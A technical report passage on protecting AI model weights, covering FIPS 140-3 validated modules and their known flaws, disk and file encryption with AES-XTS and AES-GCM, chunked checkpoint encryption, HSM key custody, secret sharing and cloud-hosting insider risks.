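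**Algorithms.** A certificate lists algorithms by name, but the security policy gives the details. The nShield 5s has two implementations of AES-GCM. One serves applications and supports keys of up to 256 bits. The other protects the administrative and client connections to the card and supports only 128-bit keys. Both are approved, and a 128-bit key is still far too long to guess. However, a buyer who requires 256-bit encryption throughout could not tell from the certificate's list that these connections don't provide it.

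**Randomness.** The card has a physical noise source with its own entropy certificate, E38. Entrust rates it at 0.89 bits of unpredictability per one-bit sample, where a perfect source would score 1. The card collects 520 samples for a seed:

520 × 0.89 ≈ 463 bits

That is well above the 256 bits that the strongest keys need, so the margin would survive some deterioration in the source.

**Roles and services.** The card has three operator roles. The Platform Crypto Officer updates firmware and resets the card, the nShield Security Officer manages the keys that define the Security World, and the User Client, typically an application, uses keys for encryption and signing. The security policy lists the services open to each role and the keys that each service can read, change or erase. Two functions, rebooting the card and finding its network address, need no authentication.

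Entrust also calculates the chance of guessing a credential. The limits are one in a million per attempt and one in 100,000 per minute. Clients connect with a key of 128-bit strength, and the card can process about 2^20 commands a minute, so an attacker's chance of success in any minute is about 2^20 × 2^-128 = 2^-108, which makes guessing impractical. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who steals the client's key from a server, since the card would accept that key as genuine.

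At startup the card checks digital signatures on its own firmware and then runs most of its algorithms on inputs with known answers. It repeats the algorithm tests every 24 hours. If a test fails, the card enters an error state and needs a reboot. These self-tests catch broken hardware and altered code, but they can't catch a mistake that was already in the firmware when Entrust signed it.

**Storage and erasure of keys.** Some important keys, including the module key that ties the card to its Security World, are stored unencrypted in the card's flash memory. The standard allows this because the physical casing protects them. A factory reset overwrites these unencrypted keys with zeros. Application keys can also exist outside the card as "key blobs", encrypted copies that servers store and load. Resetting one card does not delete those files, so an organization that wants to erase a data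 key permanently must account for every blob containing it and any other card that can open those blobs.

**Physical security.** The card's resin is hard and opaque, and Entrust tells customers to inspect it every month for damage. The card shuts down below 2°C or above 95°C, or when its supply voltage is below 8 volts or above 14.5 volts. The shutdown is meant to prevent attacks that push a chip outside its normal range to cause errors that expose keys.

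### Products with a validated module inside

NIST states its rule for federal agencies on the CMVP's current question-and-answer page: "Non-validated cryptography is viewed as providing no protection to the information or data." This is better understood as an administrative rule than as a technical claim, because a thief who took a file encrypted by a sound but unvalidated library still couldn't decrypt it without the key. Agencies can't easily tell a sound unvalidated library from a broken one, so they aren't allowed to count either as protection.

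Most buyers get a module as part of a storage system, a backup program or a cloud service. NIST allows the vendor to say that the product uses an embedded validated module, with the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but not that the product itself is validated. NIST also says there is "no assurance" that the product uses the module correctly, because validation does not cover that.

There are several ways for a product to contain a validated library and still encrypt weights outside the certificate:

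- **Wrong version.** The validated OpenSSL module is version 3.1.2. OpenSSL tells users to build the module only from certified versions, because validation takes too long to cover every release. A product with a newer module may be in good shape technically but has no certificate to point to.
- **Wrong mode.** OpenSSL also includes ordinary, unvalidated code for the same algorithms. An application that loads that code instead still gets AES, and the encrypted file looks no different.
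- **Partial use.** A storage system might use the validated module for its network connections and a separate AES routine for its disks. The weights on those disks would then count as unprotected.
- **Modified code.** If a user modifies a validated module, its validation no longer applies. The CMVP allows a user to recompile it only from unmodified source code and by the method in its security policy.
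- **Untested platform.** A user can move a Level 1 software module to another computer with a listed or compatible operating system and treat it as compliant. However, the CMVP "makes no statement" about whether the module works correctly there or how strong its keys are.

The rule on untested platforms is likely to matter for AI clusters, which often combine new processors with customized versions of Linux. An encryption library may have been tested on an ordinary server a few years older than the machine that now loads the weights. The validation can still formally apply to the newer machine, but less evidence supports it.

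NIST suggests asking the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and states that the module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. The buyer then compares the versions in the letter with the CMVP's online entry. This is a sensible check, and the word "all" matters because it rules out a storage system that uses its own AES routine. But the buyer still has to trust the vendor's statement, because neither the laboratory nor the CMVP has examined how the product calls the module.

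The CMVP's website lists each certificate as active, historical, or revoked. An active certificate is current. A historical certificate is too old or relies on something NIST no longer approves, but an agency may keep using the module if it accepts the risk. Nobody may cite a revoked certificate as proof of compliance.

Even when the version, mode and platform all match the certificate, the weights could still be exposed. The application could write a decrypted data key to a log file, the organization could give the HSM credentials to every engineer who asks, or the validated code could contain a flaw that the laboratory missed.

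### Flaws in validated products

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists every publicly cataloged vulnerability since the FIPS module's first release and marks those that affect the module. The list has 57 entries since version 3.1.2, which has the active certificate. Only six affect the module, and one of those is confined to a later version without a certificate. The other 51 are in parts of OpenSSL outside the validated boundary, though a product that uses OpenSSL may well depend on them.

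One of the six is a timing leak in ECDSA, a common digital signature algorithm. The time the module takes to compute a signature can reveal information about the private key. OpenSSL suggests avoiding the module for these signatures "where an attacker can be running in the same datacenter". Most commercial clouds meet that condition because customers share buildings and often machines. The flaw could expose a key that a server uses to prove its identity or to sign a weight file, but it does not expose AES data keys.

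OpenSSL fixed the leak in version 3.1.8, but the certificate covers 3.1.2. An organization could install the fixed module, which the certificate doesn't cover, or keep the certified module and follow the workaround. A federal system generally has to keep the certified module. The rest of OpenSSL is easier to keep up to date, because the FIPS module is a separate file that can run with a newer release.

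In a second case, penetration testers found a way in 2025 to attack Entrust's nShield Connect XC, a network appliance with an HSM card inside, through a USB port on its front panel. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) confirms the finding but stresses that the testers did not reach the embedded HSM or its keys. The attack required physical access to the appliance and time with it, and Entrust knew of no use of it against customers. Entrust released a software update that blocks the attack.

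INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59695* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in three newer appliances, the Connect XC, the nShield 5c and the nShield HSMi. Someone with full control of the appliance's operating system could alter the firmware on the board that manages the chassis, without authenticating. Of the three, only the 5c and HSMi contain the nShield 5s card. The chassis board is outside the card's boundary, so the card's certificate remained accurate after the flaw became public.

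Entrust's defense is reasonable but incomplete. The boundary held, and an HSM card is meant to keep keys safe inside a compromised machine. However, an intruder who could pose as an authorized client could get at the weights without extracting the wrapping key, because the card would unwrap data keys on request.

Validation does not test whether an approved algorithm is itself secure. NIST approved the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. The following year, researchers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted such a backdoor, NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. A module that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG correctly could still pass every test, because the weakness was in the approved design.

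The other, known as ROCA, was disclosed in 2017. Infineon security chips, including some in products validated under FIPS 140-2, chose the primes for RSA keys from far too small a set, so an attacker could sometimes compute the private key from the public one. Modules still run a test that creates a key pair and checks that its two halves match, but this test would not have detected the flaw because the keys encrypted and signed correctly.

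Defenders of the standard can answer that none of these cases contradicts what validation is meant to guarantee. NIST cautions that conformance alone is not enough, and it makes the operator responsible for deciding whether a module's protection is sufficient. Defenders can also point out that before the program began in 1995, each government office had to judge encryption products by itself, with no common requirements, and few had the expertise. A laboratory that checks algorithms against known answers will catch many ordinary mistakes that a buyer would miss.

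After validation, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security require vendors to address published vulnerabilities inside the module's boundary, and they offer a quicker form of revalidation for modules that need a security fix. Anyone can report a suspected problem. The CMVP passes credible reports to the laboratory that tested the module, and it can revoke the certificate if the problem proves serious. It is a little awkward that the laboratory reviews its own work, but the CMVP makes the final decision and can also investigate the laboratory.

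This defense is a good answer to the charge that validation is worthless, but a weaker one to the complaint about updates. OpenSSL's timing leak was public and a fix existed, but the certificate still covered only the version with the leak. An organization that has a choice can reasonably require validated modules for generating and wrapping keys, follow the vendor's security notices as closely as the certificate, and decide in advance who can approve a move to a patched but unvalidated version. Federal agencies have less freedom because they need the validated version.

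## Encrypting weights in storage

Storage systems can encrypt weights at several layers, from the drive up to the program that writes the file. Encryption at one layer hides the weights from everything below that layer but not from anything above it, so the choice of layer determines which kinds of theft the encryption prevents.

### Layers and the thieves they stop

A self-encrypting drive has a chip that encrypts everything the computer writes to the drive. Volume encryption, such as BitLocker on Windows or LUKS on Linux, does this in the operating system for a whole disk or a partition. An object store, the usual form of cloud storage, holds files as named objects and can encrypt each one as it arrives. The program that saves the model can also encrypt the file, or each tensor (array of weights) in it, before sending anything to storage.

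| Layer | Where decryption happens | Someone who takes a drive | Storage administrator | Intruder on a running server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | In the drive | Stopped once the drive loses power | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Volume | In the server that uses the volume | Stopped | Stopped only if the administrator can't log in to that server | Not stopped |
| Object store | In the storage service | Stopped | Not stopped if the administrator can grant read access | Not stopped if the server has read access |
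| File or tensor | In the program that loads the model | Stopped | Stopped if the keys are out of reach | Stopped on a storage server, but not on one that loads the model |

*Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (Brož, Čierniková et al., 2026) points out that an attacker can move an unlocked drive's data cable to another machine while keeping the drive powered. Servers run around the clock, so their drives are nearly always unlocked. In a data center, drive encryption is therefore mainly useful after a drive leaves the building, whether it was stolen or sent away for repair or disposal.

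File encryption is the only layer that reliably keeps weights from storage administrators. It fails if the key is on the storage server, as in the minimal plan for SC-12 described earlier.

### AES-XTS on drives and volumes

Drives and operating systems mostly use AES in a mode called XTS. It encrypts one sector at a time, typically 512 or 4,096 bytes, and uses two AES keys. The second key encrypts the sector's number to produce a value called the tweak, which also changes for each 16-byte block within the sector. The first key then encrypts the data:

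ciphertext = AES(first key, plaintext ⊕ tweak) ⊕ tweak

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which combines two strings bit by bit. The tweak makes two sectors with identical contents encrypt to different ciphertext.

*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010; SP 800-38E) sets out NIST's rules for XTS. It adopts an IEEE standard and adds one requirement, a limit of 2^20 AES blocks (16 MiB) on each separately encrypted unit, which is far larger than a disk sector. The designers intended XTS only for storage devices, not for data in transit.

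XTS provides no authentication because the encrypted sector has to fit in the same space as the original, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. If someone changes a bit of the encrypted data, the whole 16-byte block containing it decrypts to random values. At two bytes per parameter, an attacker who can write to the disk could scramble eight parameters at a time without causing an error. The attacker could also copy an old version of a sector back to its original position, where it would decrypt normally. Dworkin notes that XTS still resists manipulation better than NIST's other approved modes that lack authentication.

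An organization that relies on XTS for SC-28(1) therefore needs another way to detect changes, such as a signed hash of each weight file. Authenticated encryption is a better option for devices that can store extra bytes, such as tape drives. IEEE (2018) published a separate standard for authenticated encryption on these devices, which includes GCM as one of its modes.

NIST is revising SP 800-38E. In 2023, it proposed warning about a vulnerability that arises when the two XTS keys are identical. NIST (2024) decided on a fuller revision, partly because it would prefer its cryptography standards to be free to read, and the details of XTS are in the IEEE document. It said the revision might involve technical changes. The 2010 edition applies until the revision is final.

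### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

XTS can't protect data if an attacker can get the key from the drive. In the 2019 Radboud University study *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined nine solid-state drive models from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk. They assumed an attacker had taken a powered-off drive whose owner would not reveal the password.

The researchers obtained most of the drives' firmware, by downloading updates or reading it out of the drives, and traced how each drive got from the user's password to the key that encrypts the data. A sound design uses the password to compute a value needed to decrypt that key, whereas a weak one only checks the password and then uses a key the drive could have read without it.

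| Drive | Main finding | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 | The password plays no part in protecting the key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | An all-zero password also recovers the keys | Compromised |
| Sandisk X600 | Most configurations keep a copy of the master key that needs no password | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO, 850 EVO | Sound in some modes, but one older mode does not tie the key to the password | Depends on the mode |
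| Samsung 950 PRO | Same weakness, in a mode few owners are likely to use | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3, T5 (portable) | The password plays no part in protecting the key | Compromised |

On the MX100, the researchers connected a debugging device to the circuit board and changed the password check so that any password unlocked the drive. On the T5, they could not run their own code, but they unlocked the drive by restoring one 16-byte block of its stored settings to an earlier value, which showed that the password was not protecting the key. The 840 EVO also sometimes kept an unprotected copy of the key after the owner set a password, because flash drives spread writes across the chip to reduce wear. The researchers considered this mostly theoretical because normal use overwrote the old copy within about a week.

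None of these attacks broke AES. Meijer and van Gastel put much of the blame on Opal, the main industry specification for self-encrypting drives. Opal requires drives to support many passwords and many separately locked areas. It has no reference implementation, and its compliance tests check only how a drive responds to commands. BitLocker turned off its own encryption when a drive advertised hardware encryption, so many Windows users relied on these drives' encryption without knowing it.

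Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. The CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) records that Samsung recommended a firmware update for its portable drives but told owners of its internal drives to install encryption software. Western Digital, which owned Sandisk, issued an update for the X600. Microsoft changed BitLocker's default in a preview version of Windows so that it no longer relied on the drive's own encryption. The change did not affect disks already using hardware encryption, so owners had to encrypt those again.

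Seagate, whose drives the researchers had not tested, replied that its self-encrypting models were unaffected and cited their FIPS 140 certificates. The certificates are relevant evidence, but the laboratory testing behind them is not the same as an attack by outside researchers.

In the 2026 study, Brož and colleagues tested 38 drives that advertised the current version of Opal, using only documented commands and without examining the firmware. In one test they filled part of a drive with a repeating pattern, had the drive replace its key, and then read the same area. The old data, decrypted with the wrong key, should have looked random. On five drives it contained repeated blocks, which meant the drives were reusing tweaks. Two Lenovo-branded drives appeared to use the same tweak for every sector. The researchers judged the practical risk very limited because the patterns reveal little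 about the old data. Recent drives return only zeros after a key change, so the test can't detect the flaw in them.

Seven drives also had faulty random number generators. The two Lenovo drives repeated the values from 0 to 32. It is unclear from the specification whether the same generator produces a drive's encryption keys, so the result is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the keys are weak. Vendors said that several of the affected drives were no longer supported, and Micron fixed a separate fault involving sector sizes. The study did not examine how drives process passwords, so it can't show whether the failures found at Radboud persist.

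Both studies covered mainly laptop and desktop drives, and data center models may be better. Even so, both teams advise against relying on the drive alone. This is a good reason to encrypt the weight files as well, so that a flaw in the drive's firmware doesn't expose them.

### AES-GCM for files

The program that writes a file can make room for a tag, so it can use AES-GCM. Dworkin (2007), in an earlier *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies GCM for NIST as SP 800-38D. Each encryption call takes a key, the data, a nonce (a value that must never repeat under the same key) and, optionally, associated data, which GCM authenticates but does not encrypt. With the usual 96-bit nonce, a call works as follows:

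1. AES encrypts a block of zeros to produce a secret value, the hash subkey.
2. The software appends a 32-bit counter to the nonce and reserves the first counter value for the tag.
3. For each 16-byte block of data, it raises the counter by one, encrypts the result with AES and combines it with the data by exclusive-or.
4. It hashes the associated data, the ciphertext and their lengths using the hash subkey, then encrypts the result with the reserved value. The output is the tag.

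The size of the counter limits how much data one call can encrypt:

(2^32 − 2) blocks × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or just under 64 GiB

A second limit is that software that chooses nonces at random may make at most 2^32 encryption calls (about 4.3 billion) with one key. After that many calls, the chance that any two 96-bit nonces have matched is about 2^-33, just under NIST's ceiling of 2^-32.

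NIST treats keeping nonces unique as almost as important as keeping the key secret. If two encryption calls use the same key and nonce, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to get the XOR of the two plaintexts. For successive checkpoints, this could reveal which bits changed. The attacker can probably also work out the hash subkey and forge tags. Someone who knows the original contents of a chunk could then replace them with any weights of the same length, and the loader would accept them.

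The limit of 2^32 calls does not apply to software that builds each 96-bit nonce from a device number and a counter. This suits a training cluster in which many servers write parts of one checkpoint, but each server needs its own device number, and its counter must not restart. Training runs do crash and resume, so a restarted counter is a realistic way to repeat a nonce. Dworkin requires a validated module to generate the nonces itself, so an application that passes its own nonces to a validated library could break this rule despite the library's certificate.

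The 2007 edition is still the latest final version, but NIST decided in 2024 to revise it. NIST plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which doesn't affect the usual 128-bit tag. The *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledges that the limit of 2^32 calls is a significant problem for some high-volume applications. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes an additional mode, wGCM, with 256-bit blocks, 192-bit nonces and a possible limit of 2^64 calls per key. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and NIST had not yet written a draft when it issued the call.

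### A 2 TB checkpoint in chunks

GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 billion bytes (64 GiB) per call, so a 2 TB checkpoint needs at least 30 calls. Smaller chunks are more practical. Software should not use decrypted data until it has verified the tag, so with the largest chunks it would have to hold 64 GiB in memory first. One damaged bit would also invalidate the whole chunk.

Encrypting the file in 64 MiB chunks takes 29,803 calls. Storing a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each chunk adds about 0.8 MB to the file. The table shows how many 2 TB checkpoints one key can cover with random nonces.

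| Chunk size | GCM calls per checkpoint | Checkpoints per key |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 64 GiB | 30 | 143 million |
| 64 MiB | 29,803 | 144,111 |
| 1 MiB | 1,907,349 | 2,251 |
| 4 KiB | 488,281,250 | 8 |

A developer that saved a checkpoint every hour and encrypted it in 64 MiB chunks would take more than 16 years to reach the call limit for one key. Software that encrypted 4 KiB pages separately would exceed the limit on its ninth checkpoint. Dworkin also suggests encrypting no more than 2^64 blocks in total under one key, but that allows about 148 million of these checkpoints, so the number of calls is always the tighter limit here.

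Larger chunks also make tags easier to forge, because, as Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) points out, the chance of a successful forgery in GCM grows with the length of the message. With a 128-bit tag, that chance is roughly the number of blocks divided by 2^128, which is negligible for both a 64 MiB chunk (2^-106) and the largest chunk (2^-96).

Splitting the file creates a different problem. Each chunk has a valid tag of its own, so an attacker could swap two chunks and both would still decrypt correctly. The model would load with some of its weights in the wrong places. To prevent this, the software includes each chunk's identity in the associated data:

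associated data = model name, version 42, chunk 7 of 29,803

When the loader reads chunk 7, it supplies this text itself. If an attacker has put chunk 8 in its place, GCM computes a different tag from the stored one and returns an error. The version number lets the loader detect a chunk from version 41 placed in version 42, and the total lets it detect missing chunks at the end.

The loader has to get the expected version from somewhere the attacker can't change. If it reads the version from the file itself, an attacker can replace the entire file with last week's and every authentication tag will still match. A signed record of the current version, stored separately from the checkpoints, would prevent this.

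If each checkpoint has a new data key, the limit on calls per key becomes irrelevant and a leaked data key exposes only one checkpoint. A chunk from one version also fails authentication if it is moved into another, although the associated data is still needed to prevent swaps within a file. The drawback is having more keys to wrap, store and eventually destroy.

### What encryption costs in time

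*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of encryption using an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common format for weight files. The software encrypts each tensor with AES-256-GCM under its own data key. It stores the wrapped keys, nonces and tags in a signed header, which adds about 0.25 KB per tensor. The rest of the header stays readable so that a program can find and decrypt only the tensors it needs, but this also lets anyone with the file see the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

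Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds. Decryption took only 0.055 seconds of that, and copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. The table extends these measurements to a 2 TB file on a single machine and adds drive speeds from Brož and colleagues.

| Operation | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a SATA drive | 0.5 GB/s | 67 minutes |
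| Loading a 65 GB encrypted model with CryptoTensors | 0.68 GB/s | 49 minutes |
| AES-GCM decryption alone | 5.6 GB/s | 6 minutes |
| Reading from the fastest NVMe drives | 12 GB/s | 3 minutes |

With PyTorch, the 65 GB model Qwen3-32B took 95 seconds to load encrypted and 1.6 seconds unencrypted. This sixtyfold difference overstates the slowdown from encryption, because no hard drive can deliver 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the unencrypted data must already have been in memory. With NumPy, which copies the data in either case, loading took 95 seconds encrypted and 41 seconds unencrypted. Encrypted loading with PyTorch also tripled peak memory use. The extra time and memory came mostly from copying, so better software could avoid much of both.

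Meijer and van Gastel argued that self-encrypting drives had lost their speed advantage because ordinary processors now have circuits for AES. That is still true for SATA drives, but Brož and colleagues describe software encryption as a significant bottleneck on fast NVMe drives. Decryption at 5.6 GB/s would use less than half of such a drive's speed. A cluster can reduce the delay by having each server decrypt a different part of the model.

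Encryption also slows down saving. For the 300 MiB tensor it added 0.21 seconds, of which 0.046 seconds was encryption and most of the rest was copying. Suppose 100 servers each save 20 GB of a 2 TB checkpoint, and training pauses while they do it. At the measured speeds, encryption itself would add about 3 seconds to each save, and the copying would bring this to about 14 seconds:

| Time between checkpoints | Training time lost to encryption alone | Lost with copying included |
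|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Servers that save in the background would lose less training time, but they need memory for the extra copy. In the tests, saving an encrypted file raised peak memory use by about 50%.

Encrypting only some of the weights takes less time. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted 10% of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model, saving took about 5% longer. Partial encryption makes sense for a company that has changed a few tensors in a public model and wants to hide those. If the whole model is secret, encrypting 10% of the tensors would leave the other 90% readable to anyone who copied the file.

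## Hardware security modules and custody of the keys

Anyone who has an encrypted 2 TB checkpoint and its 32-byte data key can decrypt the weights. Key custody concerns who can use, copy, recover or destroy that key, and how many people have to agree first. An HSM addresses part of this by keeping the wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, where nobody can read it. The rest depends on who may send the HSM requests, who holds the recovery copies and, if the developer rents its servers, what the data center's owner can do.

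### The life of a data key

NIST's guide to managing keys is SP 800-57. The latest final version is the fifth revision, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020). A draft of the sixth, by Barker and Barker (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. The guide follows a key from generation to destruction. For the data key of a single checkpoint, the stages are roughly these:

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
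|---|---|---|
| Generation | A validated module produces 32 random bytes | A poor random seed makes the key guessable |
| Wrapping | The HSM encrypts the data key under a wrapping key | Someone keeps an unwrapped copy |
| Use | Servers obtain the data key and decrypt the checkpoint | A server leaks the key or the weights |
| Rotation | The HSM rewraps the data key, or a server re-encrypts the file under a new one | Old wrapped copies survive in backups |
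| Archiving | The wrapped key goes into long-term storage with the checkpoint | The organization loses the wrapping key |
| Destruction | The organization erases every copy of the key | It misses one |

A key's cryptoperiod is the time during which it may be used. For a symmetric key, the guide divides this into a period for encrypting and a period for decrypting, which can last much longer. A checkpoint's data key encrypts for a few minutes and then decrypts for as long as anyone needs the checkpoint. A wrapping key might wrap new data keys for a year and then stay in the HSM just to unwrap old ones.

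Barker and Barker recommend using a symmetric authentication key to protect new data for no more than two years, and to check old data for no more than three years after that. An AES-GCM data key authenticates as well as encrypts, so these figures are a reasonable starting point for weights. Barker and Barker call these periods order-of-magnitude guidelines and base them less on the strength of the cipher than on the chance that someone will get the key, which grows with time.

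The guide also says that each key should generally have only one purpose. A key that wraps data keys should not also encrypt weights or sign files, because the uses can interfere with each other and a leak does more damage. A developer with many models might therefore arrange its keys in a hierarchy:

1. A root key, which stays in the HSM and wraps the model keys.
2. A model key for each model, which wraps that model's data keys.
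3. A data key for each checkpoint, which encrypts the file.

Both the root key and the model keys are wrapping keys. The middle layer of model keys is optional, but it lets the developer give a server access to one model and not the others, and it makes old models easier to erase.

### How a server gets the key

Suppose a server is about to load version 42 of a model. The wrapped data key is in a small file next to the checkpoint. With AES key wrap, a NIST-approved method for encrypting keys, the wrapped key is 40 bytes long, with 32 bytes for the key itself and 8 that let the HSM detect changes.

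1. The server opens an encrypted connection to the HSM and proves its identity with its own credential.
2. It sends the 40-byte wrapped key and names the model key that opens it.
3. The HSM checks that this server may use that model key, then unwraps the data key internally.
4. The HSM encrypts the data key so that only this server can read it, and sends it back.
5. The server recovers the data key and decrypts the checkpoint, chunk by chunk.
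6. The server erases the data key from its memory. The decrypted weights stay there while the model runs.

Step 4 is necessary because an HSM in approved mode, such as Entrust's nShield 5s, won't export a secret key in readable form. It can instead encrypt the data key under the server's public key. Some applications avoid the restriction by having the HSM decrypt the 32-byte data key as ordinary data, so that its rules on exporting keys don't apply. The key is then protected only by the connection on its way to the server.

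The weights never pass through the HSM, mainly because it is too slow. The certified key-wrapping tests on the nShield 5s cover inputs of up to 4,096 bits (512 bytes), and a 2 TB file contains about 3.9 billion pieces of that size. At the card's limit of roughly a million commands a minute, processing them would take 62 hours, whereas an ordinary processor can decrypt the file in about six minutes.

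The HSM protects the wrapping key and records who used it. An HSM fast enough to decrypt the whole file wouldn't make the weights much safer, because it would have to send the decrypted weights back to the same server, which needs them to run the model.

### Dual control and split knowledge

Some operations, such as copying the root key to another HSM, are too dangerous for one administrator to perform alone. Dual control requires two or more people to take part in an operation. Split knowledge divides a secret so that no one person knows all of it. The two are often used together, but an HSM can enforce dual control by requiring two people to log in, without either of them knowing any part of the key.

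M-of-N approval is a more flexible version in which any M people in a group of N can act. An HSM can enforce it by counting approvals while the whole key stays inside. For a recovery copy outside the HSM, the usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a key into N shares so that any M of them can recover the key, but fewer than M reveal nothing about it.

A 3-of-5 scheme hides the secret in a quadratic curve, because three points determine such a curve and two don't. Take a toy secret, 42, and do all the arithmetic modulo 101 (divide by 101 and keep the remainder). The dealer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and forms

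f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101)

Each holder receives the value of f at a different point:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

The secret is f(0), and any three holders can calculate it with a standard formula. If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, the formula gives

3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, and −59 + 101 = 42

If holders 1 and 2 have left the company, the other three use different multipliers and get the same answer:

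10 × 37 − 15 × 89 + 6 × 50 = −665, and −665 + 7 × 101 = 42

Holders 1 and 2 can't recover the secret by combining only their two shares. They can work out that it equals the third holder's share plus 5 (mod 101), but that share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A real scheme works the same way with a 256-bit key and much larger numbers.

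Simply cutting the key into pieces is worse. If four people each hold 8 bytes of a 32-byte key, any three of them need to guess only the remaining 8 bytes, and if one piece is lost, the key can't be recovered without guessing that piece.

### A key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating an important key. For a root key with 3-of-5 recovery, it might go as follows:

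1. Staff bring a new HSM into a room with no network connection and check its model, firmware and mode against its certificate.
2. The HSM generates the root key internally.
3. The HSM splits a recovery copy into five shares and writes each one to a smart card. Each holder sets a PIN that the others don't see.
4. Three holders restore the key to a second HSM, which then unwraps a test key that the first one wrapped.
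5. The holders seal their cards in numbered, tamper-evident bags and take them to separate places.
6. The witnesses sign a record of every step, including the bag numbers.

Step 4 is worth doing because it can reveal a faulty card before the key protects anything valuable. Completing the ceremony doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow the rules later. Two holders might leave their cards in the same safe, or one might take over another's card after a resignation. Periodic checks of the cards and their holders are therefore necessary.

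### Losing a key

Losing a data key makes one checkpoint unreadable, but losing the root key could do the same to every model whose keys it protects, including some that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Keeping a recovery copy of the root key helps to meet SC-12(1) but gives thieves another copy to steal.

Secret sharing gives a better tradeoff between the two risks. Suppose that in a given year each copy or share has a 5% chance of being lost and, separately, a 5% chance of being stolen. If these events are independent, the chances are:

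| Arrangement | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five complete copies | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The 5% is made up, and assuming independence is optimistic, because a fire could destroy several shares in one building, or a manager might pressure several holders who report to them. Still, the comparison shows why making more complete copies is a poor way to protect a key whose theft would be as bad as its loss.

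An attacker who can delete the root key can also cause a loss deliberately, or threaten to, and so hold the company to ransom without stealing a model. Deletion should therefore need several approvals and take effect only after a delay of days or weeks, so that someone has time to cancel it.

### Keys in another company's data center

Many developers run their models on rented servers. They can store the wrapping keys in the cloud provider's key service, rent a dedicated HSM in the provider's building, or keep the keys outside the cloud. The choice affects whom an attacker would need to bribe and whom a court could order to act.

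| Arrangement | Who could be bribed to release a key | Who could be compelled |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's key service | The developer's administrators, or provider staff who control the service's software | The developer or the provider |
| Dedicated HSM | The developer's administrators; provider staff could take the device but lack the credentials to use it | The developer; the provider could surrender the device but not a usable key |
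| HSM outside the cloud | The developer's administrators, or staff of whoever hosts the HSM | The developer, or an outside host that can use the key |

With a provider's key service, the developer decides who may use each key, but the provider runs the software that enforces those decisions. A well-designed service may prevent any one engineer from extracting a key, but the developer must still trust the provider not to change the software for its own reasons or under a legal order. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require a provider to disclose data in its possession, custody or control even if it is stored abroad.

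A dedicated HSM gives the developer its own device and credentials. The provider supplies power and a network connection and could cut off either, but it would have to defeat the HSM's protections to use the keys. This is a substantial improvement if the developer controls the credentials, but a smaller one if the developer keeps them on a server in the same cloud.

Of these arrangements, only keeping the keys outside the provider would clearly satisfy SC-12(6), which requires physical control of the keys. The provider then has encrypted files and wrapped keys, and each server sends the wrapped keys to an outside HSM to be unwrapped. The extra delay would matter less for loading a model, which may need only one unwrapping before several minutes of decryption, than for a database that unwraps keys constantly. Reliability is a bigger concern because a replacement server can't start while the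 connection to the HSM is down, although running servers can continue.

Secret sharing helps more against bribery than against a court order. Someone would have to bribe three holders of a 3-of-5 key, but a single order to their employer might compel all five. Spreading the shares among separate organizations in different countries would make compulsion harder, but it would also slow recovery in an emergency.

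None of these arrangements protects the weights from someone who controls the rented server while the model runs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem in a dispute about version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could give such a team physical access to the machines running Anthropic's models. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

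Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover the scenario because it excluded "sophisticated insiders", people with access to systems that process weights. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams that stole from partners. Habryka thought it unnatural to count another company's executives as insiders, and estimated that doing so would expand the group from 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights.

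Habryka has the better reading of the word "insider", in my view of the plain text, though that doesn't make the theft likely.

Moving the wrapping keys out of the cloud would settle only part of the dispute, because an executive who can access a running server doesn't need the wrapping key.

### Rotation

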